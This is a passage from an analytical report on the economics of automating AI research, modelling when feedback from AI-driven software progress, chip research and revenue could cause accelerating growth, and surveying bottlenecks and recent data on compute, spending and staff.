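Cunningham and colleagues show how to estimate the automated share, a, from a company's spending. If the company minimizes the cost of its research, each input's weight equals its share of the research budget, so a is the share spent on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for this spending. The fraction of tasks or lines of code that AI produces is a different measure. A company whose AI writes 80 percent of its code may have a much lower a, because writing code is only one part of research.

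Partial automation also amplifies growth in outside inputs. In the next table r is 1.2, and staff and compute both grow at 0.20 a year:

| Automated share (a) | a · r | Long-run g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| 0.90 | 1.08 | no steady rate; growth keeps accelerating |

Automating the first half of research raises long-run growth from 0.24 to 0.60, and automating the next quarter raises it to 2.40. Modest feedback can therefore become strong after a moderate increase in the automated share, with no change in r.

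A rising share also speeds up growth while it is rising, because it moves weight from scarce human effort to more plentiful AI effort. This adds a further term to the equation:

(dg/dt) / g = (aλ − β)g + λ · (da/dt) · ln(AC/L)

AC and L are both in units of one human researcher's work. Suppose AI supplies ten times as much effort as people, and the automated share is 0.7 and rises by 0.1 a year. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and g at 0.83, the first term lowers the growth rate by about 7 percent a year and the new term raises it by about 14 percent. Growth therefore accelerates with staff and compute fixed, even though a · r is only 0.84.

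If the share then stops at 0.8, the new term disappears. Since a · r is 0.96, the growth rate starts to fall, by a little under 2 percent a year at first. A company could therefore pass the frozen-inputs test for several years only because AI was taking over more of its research, and fail it as soon as that stopped.

A claim that feedback will become self-sustaining depends on forecasting both that AI will take over enough of the research and that r will stay high enough as easy ideas run out. Each forecast needs its own evidence. AI could take over nearly all research while r was 0.8, or r could be 2 while the automated share stayed at 0.4. Neither case would produce lasting acceleration on fixed compute.

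Tadepalli builds the same distinction into a model in which research consists of many interdependent tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks, and the research workforce stops growing. Lasting acceleration requires both to improve fast enough relative to the rising difficulty of research.

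In this model, AI never automates the last task, but acceleration can continue if the share of tasks that need people shrinks fast enough with each gain in A. The speed of automation then matters more than when it finishes, and companies can measure that speed now.

### Notation for the threshold

Papers on this subject write the same condition in different ways. Ord's r, as mentioned earlier, is the exponent 1 + λ − β.

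Cunningham and colleagues use a "total elasticity", the percentage rise in dA/dt when A rises by 1 percent, counting every way A affects research. The elasticity is 1 − β when only people do research and 1 − β + aλ when AI supplies a share a of the effort. With full automation, it equals Ord's r.

| Example | a · r | Total elasticity | λa − β | Growth on fixed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, full automation | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | accelerates |
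| λ = 0.5, β = 0.5, full automation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | stays constant |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.5, full automation | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | slows down |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, half automated | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | slows down |

The thresholds agree because 1 − β + aλ exceeds 1 exactly when aλ exceeds β, and dividing by β gives a · r > 1. Under full automation, Ord's r and λ/β are also equal when β is 1. Chan and colleagues use a β of 1.01, which is close enough to 1 that their values give about 1.39 in both notations.

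Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition as a product of two factors. The first is the return to research, r. The second is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 percent rise in A, which is a in the Cobb-Douglas mix. They split the second into the effect of software efficiency on AI capabilities and the effect of those capabilities on research effort, so that researchers can try to measure each one.

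All these versions treat compute and staff as set outside the model. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth can then become explosive when the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if the software loop alone could not.

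## When AI revenue pays for more research and chips

The frozen-inputs test holds the stock of chips fixed even when AI's own revenue would have paid for more. A looser test lets a company keep buying chips and hiring people, but only with what its AI earns. An acceleration that passes only the looser test needs more chips but no outside money.

When AI revenue pays for better AI, economists call this an economic feedback loop. The loop also operates across the whole economy, as AI raises output and investors put part of the increase into chips, factories and research. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, higher output also funds data collection, which could ease another possible bottleneck.

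A company's main source of money can change within a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025 and had $4.5 billion in revenue, so more than half the money had to come from other sources, mainly investors. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) says Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter. On these figures, sales could cover the whole compute bill, although Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than OpenAI's method would. The investors' money also depended at least partly on AI's success, because investors pay for revenue they expect later.

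### How several loops combine

Davidson and colleagues model a network of research sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. In this technological loop, for example, better chips can run more AI software researchers, and better software can help design chips. The technological and economic loops together can outweigh diminishing returns and make growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

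A much simpler model than theirs shows how the loops add up. Let AI effort be all the work that AI systems can do. It equals A · H · K, where A is software efficiency, H is the compute that a dollar's worth of chips provides, and K is the amount of money invested in working chips. If x is the growth rate of AI effort, then

x = g_A + g_H + g_K

Suppose the number of human workers stays fixed. If AI has a share a of software research, research input grows at a · x, and software efficiency tends to grow at r times that rate. Chip design works the same way, with its own automated share a_H and its own returns r_H. If investors always put the same fraction of output into chips, K tends to grow as fast as output. Output grows at s · x, where s is the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more AI effort. So

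g_A = a · r · x
g_H = a_H · r_H · x
g_K = s · x

Adding these gives the condition for explosive growth:

a · r + a_H · r_H + s > 1

The terms r and r_H reflect diminishing returns. If the sum is below 1, growth fades unless outside inputs keep growing. When s and a_H are zero, the condition reduces to the familiar a · r > 1.

In the table, AI does all software research, and r_H is 5, the rough value for Moore's law:

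| Case | Software research | Chip research | Investment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software r of 0.8, no automation elsewhere | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Software r of 0.8, 5% automation elsewhere | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.10 |
| Software r of 0.6, 5% automation elsewhere | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Software r of 0.6, 10% automation elsewhere | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.20 |

In the second case, neither software research nor the small amount of automation elsewhere would be enough on its own. Chip research contributes most of the extra 0.30 because its returns are high. The value of 5 used for those returns may be too high, since it comes from decades when chips were further from their physical limits.

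Trammell and Korinek review what would happen if AI could do essentially all work. They find that fully automating production would greatly raise economic growth even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. The investment term also explains this result, since in the simple model s would be 1 and the investment loop alone would reach the threshold. Automating research would speed up the transformation, but they conclude that it might not be enough without automated production.

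### The six-year singularity

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation in other sectors, it reaches a singularity within six years.

This result depends on full automation of software research, which the simulation assumes. It also depends on the strength of the loops, which the simulation bases on recent trends. If returns to software research fall as easy ideas run out, the sum of the loops can drop below 1, as it does in the third row of the table.

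A singularity can be more than six years away even when the sum is above 1. In the earlier example of a company that replaced all its researchers with AI, r was 1.2 and the singularity was about 12 years away. A shorter time requires stronger feedback, a faster start or a large jump in research input when AI takes over. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, so the result also depends on an assumption about the speed of automation.

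### A permanent rise without an explosion

Even below the threshold, the economic loop can permanently raise growth. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson show this in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) for research that relies more heavily on capital, which in AI mostly means compute. The number of scientists grows only as fast as the population, but a growing economy can keep adding capital. When capital matters more in research, investment raises scientists' productivity, which speeds up growth and pays for more investment.

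Let k be capital's weight in research and n the growth rate of the workforce. In the long run, capital grows as fast as output, at g + n, where g is now the growth rate of the economy's technology. Research input therefore grows at k(g + n) + (1 − k)n, or n + kg. Since long-run growth is r times the growth of research input,

g = r · n / (1 − k · r)

This is the earlier formula for partial automation, with capital's weight in place of the automated share. Besiroglu and his co-authors illustrate it with β at 0.5 and an exponent of 0.4 on scientists' work. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, productivity grows by about 0.9 percent a year when capital gets 5 percent of research spending, and by 2.1 percent when it gets 34 percent. Part of the increase comes from a higher r, because the example raises capital's contribution without lowering the scientists'. At a capital share of about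 56 percent, k · r reaches 1 and there is no longer a steady growth rate. Their model rules this case out by assumption.

One study measured how much capital matters in AI research using 136 results in two computer-vision tasks, image recognition and object detection. It compared each model's improvement over the standard models of its time with the compute it used and an estimate of its authors' skill. The results imply that a cost-minimizing laboratory would spend 29 to 44 percent of its research budget on compute. In most fields of American science and engineering, capital accounts for less than 20 percent of research spending.

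In their model, productivity would grow 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year if all American research came to depend on capital as much as computer vision research does. That is 1.7 to 2 times the average of 1.2 percent from 1948 to 2021. Growth would accelerate only until it reached a new steady rate.

Extending the findings from computer vision to all research is a large step, because both vision tasks had plenty of labelled data and a clear measure of success, which many scientific problems lack. Besiroglu and colleagues expect researchers to create the missing data where it is valuable enough, but they didn't test this. Their data also end in 2021, before AI systems could do much research themselves, so the study measures the value of compute to human researchers, not the value of research done by AI.

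### Who decides how much to invest

In the simple model, investors put a fixed share of output into chips. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, instead has an imaginary planner choose how much to invest in chips, in software and hardware research, and in other capital. The planner seeks the most valuable path of consumption over time, so it will reduce consumption now if it expects automation to raise later consumption enough to make up for the loss.

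Fast expansion is costly in GATE. The cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion. Suppose the exponent is 3, and let z be the number of chips added in a year divided by the number already working. With the model's other cost parameter set to one year, the average cost per chip is then

[(1 + z)³ − 1] / 3z

times the normal price. Adding half the existing stock in a year costs about 1.6 times the normal price per chip, and adding twice the existing stock costs about 4.3 times the normal price. Chips also lose value quickly, at around 30 percent a year by one estimate that the GATE paper cites, so even a constant stock needs steady spending.

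The planner's spending increases the compute available for training, and larger training runs let AI do more kinds of work. Each tenfold increase in compute, adjusted for better software, automates the same additional share of tasks from a starting point until full automation. If full automation takes four such increases, each one automates a quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start. Compute also runs the AI workers, and the extra output they produce funds further investment.

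This version of GATE does not model AI automating research. Investment still improves software and chips, but the surge in growth comes mainly from a fast-growing AI workforce in the rest of the economy. The model therefore shows what the economic loop could achieve without AI doing much of the research.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world output can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year takes 50 to 70 percent automation. They then add three obstacles: companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who lose tasks to AI can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation and exceeds 30 percent around full automation.

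The model's investment figures are much less convincing. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, while actual spending was in the hundreds of billions. Adding the first two obstacles lowers this share only to about 15 percent. The default version also predicts that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They interpret the investment gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but also say investors may see something the model leaves out. Either way, GATE is better evidence of what the loop could do if investors acted like its planner than of what investors will do.

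### Delays, doubts and shortages

The *GATE* paper cites an estimate that new chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Hardware gains also reach only new chips, whereas software gains can be used immediately on every existing chip. A delay doesn't change the sum of the loops, but it slows each cycle. If the delay can't shrink towards zero, a loop that depends on new factories can't produce a true singularity, by the same reasoning Ord applied to the time needed to develop AI systems.

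Investors can shorten the wait by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, as Anthropic's did in 2025. That works only while they expect the revenue to come. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* concludes that there isn't enough public data to tell whether revenue will catch up before the capital available for AI runs out. Potlogea and Ho add that investors may fear future regulation or special taxes on AI profits.

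Revenue may also lag behind research ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work needs. AI could improve quickly in the narrow capabilities while customers still find it unreliable in the broad ones, which would make the software loop strong but leave the economic loop weak.

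When chips or electricity are scarce, some of the extra revenue goes to higher prices instead of more compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for supply. After that increase, a company would have to spend about 30 percent more to get the same amount of compute.

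### A single boost or lasting growth in revenue

Suppose a new product triples a company's revenue, which then levels off. The company can afford three times as much research, but after that its research budget stops growing too. In the earlier example of a boom with human researchers, research input had to double every year to hold the growth rate at 0.83. At constant prices, tripled revenue pays for about 19 months of such doubling. After that, revenue would also have to double every year to sustain the same growth rate.

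The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, from a yearly rate of $30 billion to $105 billion. You and Bye write that coding agents may have become useful enough to bring a burst of sales, as ChatGPT did earlier. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 after ChatGPT's launch, then only threefold in 2024. But they write that new abilities could also keep opening new markets, which could keep revenue growing quickly for longer.

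It therefore matters whether sales grow because models improve or because more customers adopt existing ones. Adoption alone can raise revenue for years, but that growth slows as the market fills up. For the loop to continue, improvements in AI must keep bringing in enough new revenue to pay for the growing cost of research.

Leading AI companies can also get a one-time boost in compute by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. Once they use most of it, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's total. For their compute to keep quadrupling every year after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres each year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

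## What could stop or slow the feedback loop

When AI does all the research, the r > 1 test assumes that research input can grow in step with software efficiency for as long as progress lasts. But research also takes experiments and time, and if either runs short, the feedback loop can weaken even if r is above 1.

### Experiments need compute

AI researchers learn which ideas work mainly by training models and comparing the results, which takes chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple test overstates the case for an explosion if progress depends on experiments and better software doesn't much reduce the computing power they need. Hardware and software have improved at similar rates in the past, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas.

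Economists use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula to describe how easily one input can replace another. If N is AI labour and E is the compute for experiments, research input is

R = [α · N^ρ + (1−α) · E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on labour, and ρ (rho) measures how easily the two inputs replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function used earlier, in which enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. When ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits output.

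The formula implies a ceiling when ρ is negative. As N grows, N^ρ shrinks towards zero, so the labour term disappears and R approaches (1−α)^(1/ρ) · E. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion, gives an example with α at 0.5, E at 1 and ρ at −0.2, which puts the ceiling at 0.5^(−5), or 32. With these values, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

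The table shows how research input approaches the ceiling while compute stays fixed:

| AI labour (start = 1) | R if ρ = 0 | R if ρ = −0.2 | R if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Davidson applies the formula directly to the pace of progress, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold ceiling on research input allows the pace to rise only 8-fold.

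The loop stops accelerating well before it reaches the ceiling. The earlier condition a · r > 1 still applies if *a* stands for the weight of AI labour relative to experiment compute. That weight falls as labour becomes plentiful. At ρ = −0.2, the weight starts at one half and drops to a fifth once AI labour has grown 1,000-fold, so the value r must exceed for acceleration rises from 2 to 5.

In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI took an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. It concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't tell how Epoch AI got the tenfold figure, but the formula gives a similar result. At ρ = −0.4, acceleration needs an r above 3.5 by the time AI labour has grown tenfold.

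Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments, not compute itself. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A. R does too, whatever the value of ρ, so the threshold returns to r > 1.

A sceptic can argue that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing progress. This is weaker evidence about any single company, which may have kept running as many of these experiments by raising its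 experiment budget along with its training budget. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that labour and compute look like substitutes in one model and complements in another that accounts for the size of frontier systems.

Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply well to AI research. They usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the value of more workers, but AI systems doing research would also become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Bottlenecks also appear weaker in estimates over longer periods, perhaps because firms gradually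 develop methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI systems might develop such methods in days or weeks.

A commenter on Davidson's post objects to the formula. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that more compute would be nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying it. The objection is much weaker if the formula uses the number of near-frontier experiments instead of compute, because that number has changed far less.

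Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible. He thinks limited compute would then do little to slow the early stages of an explosion. But in the table, the results for those two values differ threefold once AI labour has grown 1,000-fold, so the slowdown may start earlier than he suggests. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

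### Tasks that still need people

The same formula can describe research as a set of tasks, some done by AI and some by people. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, assume that the tasks are complements, so as AI gets faster at its tasks, the slowest remaining ones come to determine how fast research advances. The economist William Baumol described a similar effect in whole economies, where industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending because everything else gets cheaper.

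If ρ is −1 and AI does its share of the tasks at unlimited speed, research input is S/s², where S is the number of human researchers and s is the share of tasks they still do. This is 4 times what the researchers would produce alone if they still do half the tasks, 100 times if they do a tenth, and 10,000 times if they do a hundredth. The gain is so large because each remaining human task gets more researchers, and fewer tasks are limited by how fast people work.

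If s stops shrinking, research input stops growing and the growth rate of A starts to fall. Under the Cobb-Douglas mix, growth could explode even while humans still do part of the research. Aghion and colleagues find that this can't happen with complementary tasks if any task remains unautomated.

Steady automation isn't enough for lasting acceleration either. Suppose the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a rate of 0.10 a year while the number of researchers stays constant. If ρ is −1, research input grows at a rate of 0.20 a year, and if r is 1.2, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at 0.24. Automating about a tenth of the remaining tasks each year therefore produces the same long-run growth as expanding research staff by 22 percent a year.

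For growth to keep accelerating, the share of tasks left to people must shrink faster and faster, which is possible if better software speeds up automation. r must also be above 1, as it must under full automation. When ρ is −1, each doubling of A has to remove at least a quarter of the remaining human tasks if r is 1.2, or about 16 percent if r is 2. Tadepalli's model and that of Davidson and colleagues have similar requirements.

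Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, simulate how long the last tasks to be automated could delay explosive growth in the American economy. They estimate that 87 percent of the growth in private-sector productivity since 1950 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after that year. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite, but only around 2060, when AI takes over the last tasks.

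These dates don't carry over directly to AI software. Much of the economy involves physical work, while AI research happens mostly on computers, where the last human tasks could be automated sooner. Jones and Tonetti also identified automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. Their mechanism still applies if AI research has even a few essential tasks that only people can do well. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

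Even if AI automated every human research task, some bottlenecks would remain. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and face physical limits. If research depends on an input that even a superintelligent system can barely improve, that input will eventually limit how fast research advances.

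### Work that must happen in order

In the Jones law, a λ below 1 accounts for duplicated effort, but enough researchers could still double software efficiency in ten minutes. Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

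Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology. It covers the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents. At any moment it limits how much research effort a company can use productively, and extra effort adds nothing until the technology improves.

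After full automation, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as research input grows, the usual r > 1 test still works. If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

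With this limit, φ in the Jones law is the number of times usable research input doubles when A doubles once. If the limit applies from the first day to the company from earlier, with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and a starting growth rate of 0.83, the singularity is still about 12 years away when usable input keeps pace with A, so that φ is 1. If φ is 0.9, it is about 30 years away. At φ = 1/r, about 0.83, the growth rate stays constant, and below that it falls.

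Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers, rather than of ways to use them, has usually held back progress. If so, historical data can show how progress responds to more researchers when they are scarce, but not how quickly the limit on using them would rise once AI made them abundant. A historical r above 1 therefore doesn't settle whether automation would cause an explosion. The data can still count against an explosion, because in Trammell's model an r below 1 rules one out if inputs stay fixed.

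Part of the limit comes from the experiments. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments in parallel but can't make each one arbitrarily short. The rest comes from coordination, since a million researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and can learn from each other's results. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records at once. Trammell expects this to raise the limit sharply when AI takes over the research, though perhaps only once.

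Progress can also speed up without more parallel work. AIs doing research may get better at choosing which experiments to run, or companies may learn to make them think less alike. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, and that today's AI copies have the same biases.

Nobody has good estimates of how fast the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. The results would show the group size at which extra agents stop helping, and whether better coordination tools raise it.

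### The time each cycle takes

Even perfectly coordinated researchers need time to turn one AI system into a better one. This generation time, as Ord calls it, can last months. He compares the process to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap each time.

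Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and that A must grow without limit over those cycles. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on never add up to more than two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so they rule out a singularity.

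A lower limit on generation time can prevent a singularity. Suppose each cycle doubles A, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many cycles then fit into 60 months, so A goes to infinity by that date. If no cycle can take less than a month, A follows almost the same path for the first 50 months, doubling 17 times, but doubles only ten more times in the next ten months. Its growth rate rises sixfold, from 1.39 to 8.3 per year, and then stays constant.

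If each six-month cycle squared A (starting above 1), growth would accelerate forever, but A would be finite on any given date. Ord considers this kind of growth, faster than exponential but with no singularity, the default once a model includes generation time. Aghion and colleagues call it a Type I growth explosion, as distinct from a true singularity.

A continuous model can produce the same pattern. If dA/dt = A · ln A, the growth rate g is ln A, so each doubling of A adds the same amount to g. Under the Jones law with full automation and r above 1, each doubling instead raises g by the same percentage, which leads to a singularity. Ord thinks g could rise by equal amounts if A measures the number of AI researchers and each researcher's contribution grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

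These patterns are hard to tell apart in data. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, A would never become infinite, though the first three months might look like the start of a singularity. Ord concludes that researchers can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity from returns measured over a limited period unless they already know the form of the growth equation.

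A feedback loop can pass the frozen-inputs test without leading to a singularity. Progress also doesn't need to keep accelerating to be disruptive. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

Feedback loops differ widely in how long each cycle takes. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, while improving the training process could take months and changing the tools around a model only seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves too. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate until the important cycles were as short as possible, then continue at a fast but steady rate until it approached a final limit.

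### Limits to software efficiency

Under the Jones law, A can rise forever if β stays constant. But any real program must need some minimum amount of compute to do a task. As software approaches that minimum, further gains get much harder to find, so β rises, r falls below 1, and returns-driven acceleration ends.

AI systems that do research might postpone this slowdown. As knowledge accumulates, human researchers have to learn more before they can contribute. Aghion and colleagues think AI could avoid much of that burden, but it can't add to the number of improvements that exist.

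Acceleration can end long before software reaches its limit. Suppose AI does all the research on fixed compute, λ stays at 0.6, and β starts at 0.4 but rises by 0.05 with each tenfold gain in A. The growth rate starts at 0.83 per year and climbs for about six years, peaking at 2.5 times its starting value. At that point A has risen 10,000-fold, β has reached 0.6, and r has fallen from 1.5 to 1. The growth rate then declines, returning to its starting value after another 10,000-fold gain, which takes about six more years. In total, software efficiency rises 100-million-fold in about 12 years, compared with 22 years at the original growth rate.

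Progress could stall before AI reaches its ultimate limits. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network could be far less efficient than some other kind of AI. Progress might also stall because some skills lack training data, or because the AI that started the process had weaknesses it could not overcome.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could still become 10^6 to 10^16 times more efficient after AI has fully automated AI research. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year from software gains and additional chips combined, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. The range is an input to Forethought's simulations, not a measurement of how close today's software is to its limit.

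## How fast inputs have grown and when that growth could slow

Under the Jones law, the long-run pace of software progress depends on how fast inputs such as chips, data centres and staff grow. AI companies are spending record sums on these inputs, but progress could start to slow even in a record year if the inputs grow more slowly than before.

Forecasts for 2027 show how this could happen. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 106 percent more than in 2025. It expects them to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, a rise of 60 percent. The increase in dollars is larger in 2027, but the growth rate falls from 0.72 to 0.47 log points. If r were 1.2 and research input grew in step with this spending, the long-run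 growth rate of software efficiency would fall from 0.87 to 0.56.

### Current growth rates

| Input | Period | Growth per year | Log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chip capacity sold | 2023 | about 6-fold | 1.79 |
| New AI chip capacity sold | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 0.92 |
| AI computing power installed worldwide | 2025 | about 3-fold | 1.10 |
| OpenAI's computing power | 2024 and 2025 | about 4-fold | 1.39 |
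| Compute used to train the leading language models | since 2020 | about 5-fold | 1.61 |
| Capital spending of nine cloud companies | 2026 (forecast) | 2.1-fold | 0.72 |
| OpenAI's staff | recent years | 1.6-fold | 0.47 |

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. Growth was much faster in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

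Growth in raw computing power may understate growth in AI labour. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and fast links between chips, as well as on arithmetic speed. For a company that wants to run AI researchers, the growth in agent capacity is the more relevant figure.

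The leading developers have expanded faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, less than it now spends in a typical week. Training compute for the leading language models has grown even faster, by about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's range is four- to sixfold).

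Staff numbers have grown much more slowly. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). Anthropic started from a smaller base and has roughly tripled its staff each year.

Growth in capital spending, unlike growth in chip sales, sped up in 2026. Capital spending had been growing by about 70 percent a year at the largest American cloud companies. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Some of the extra money pays for data centres that have not opened yet, and some probably goes to higher prices, so dollar figures can overstate the 2026 surge in inputs.

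### Cash, debt and the size of the economy

In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by 70 percent a year, while their cash from operations was growing by 23 percent. If those trends continued, the companies' combined free cash flow, which is operating cash minus capital spending, would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's free cash flow would reach zero in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of 2027.

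Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta had already turned negative by the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a large inventory bill. 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) puts the combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders at minus $25 billion for the quarter. Their cash spending on equipment and buildings had risen 108 percent in a year, while their operating cash flow had risen only 10 percent.

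Companies with negative free cash flow can keep spending by drawing on reserves, selling shares or borrowing. Meta still holds over $82 billion in cash and securities, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. Younger companies can borrow against expected revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors lend to a separate company, which buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and the chip supplier Broadcom covers part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying.

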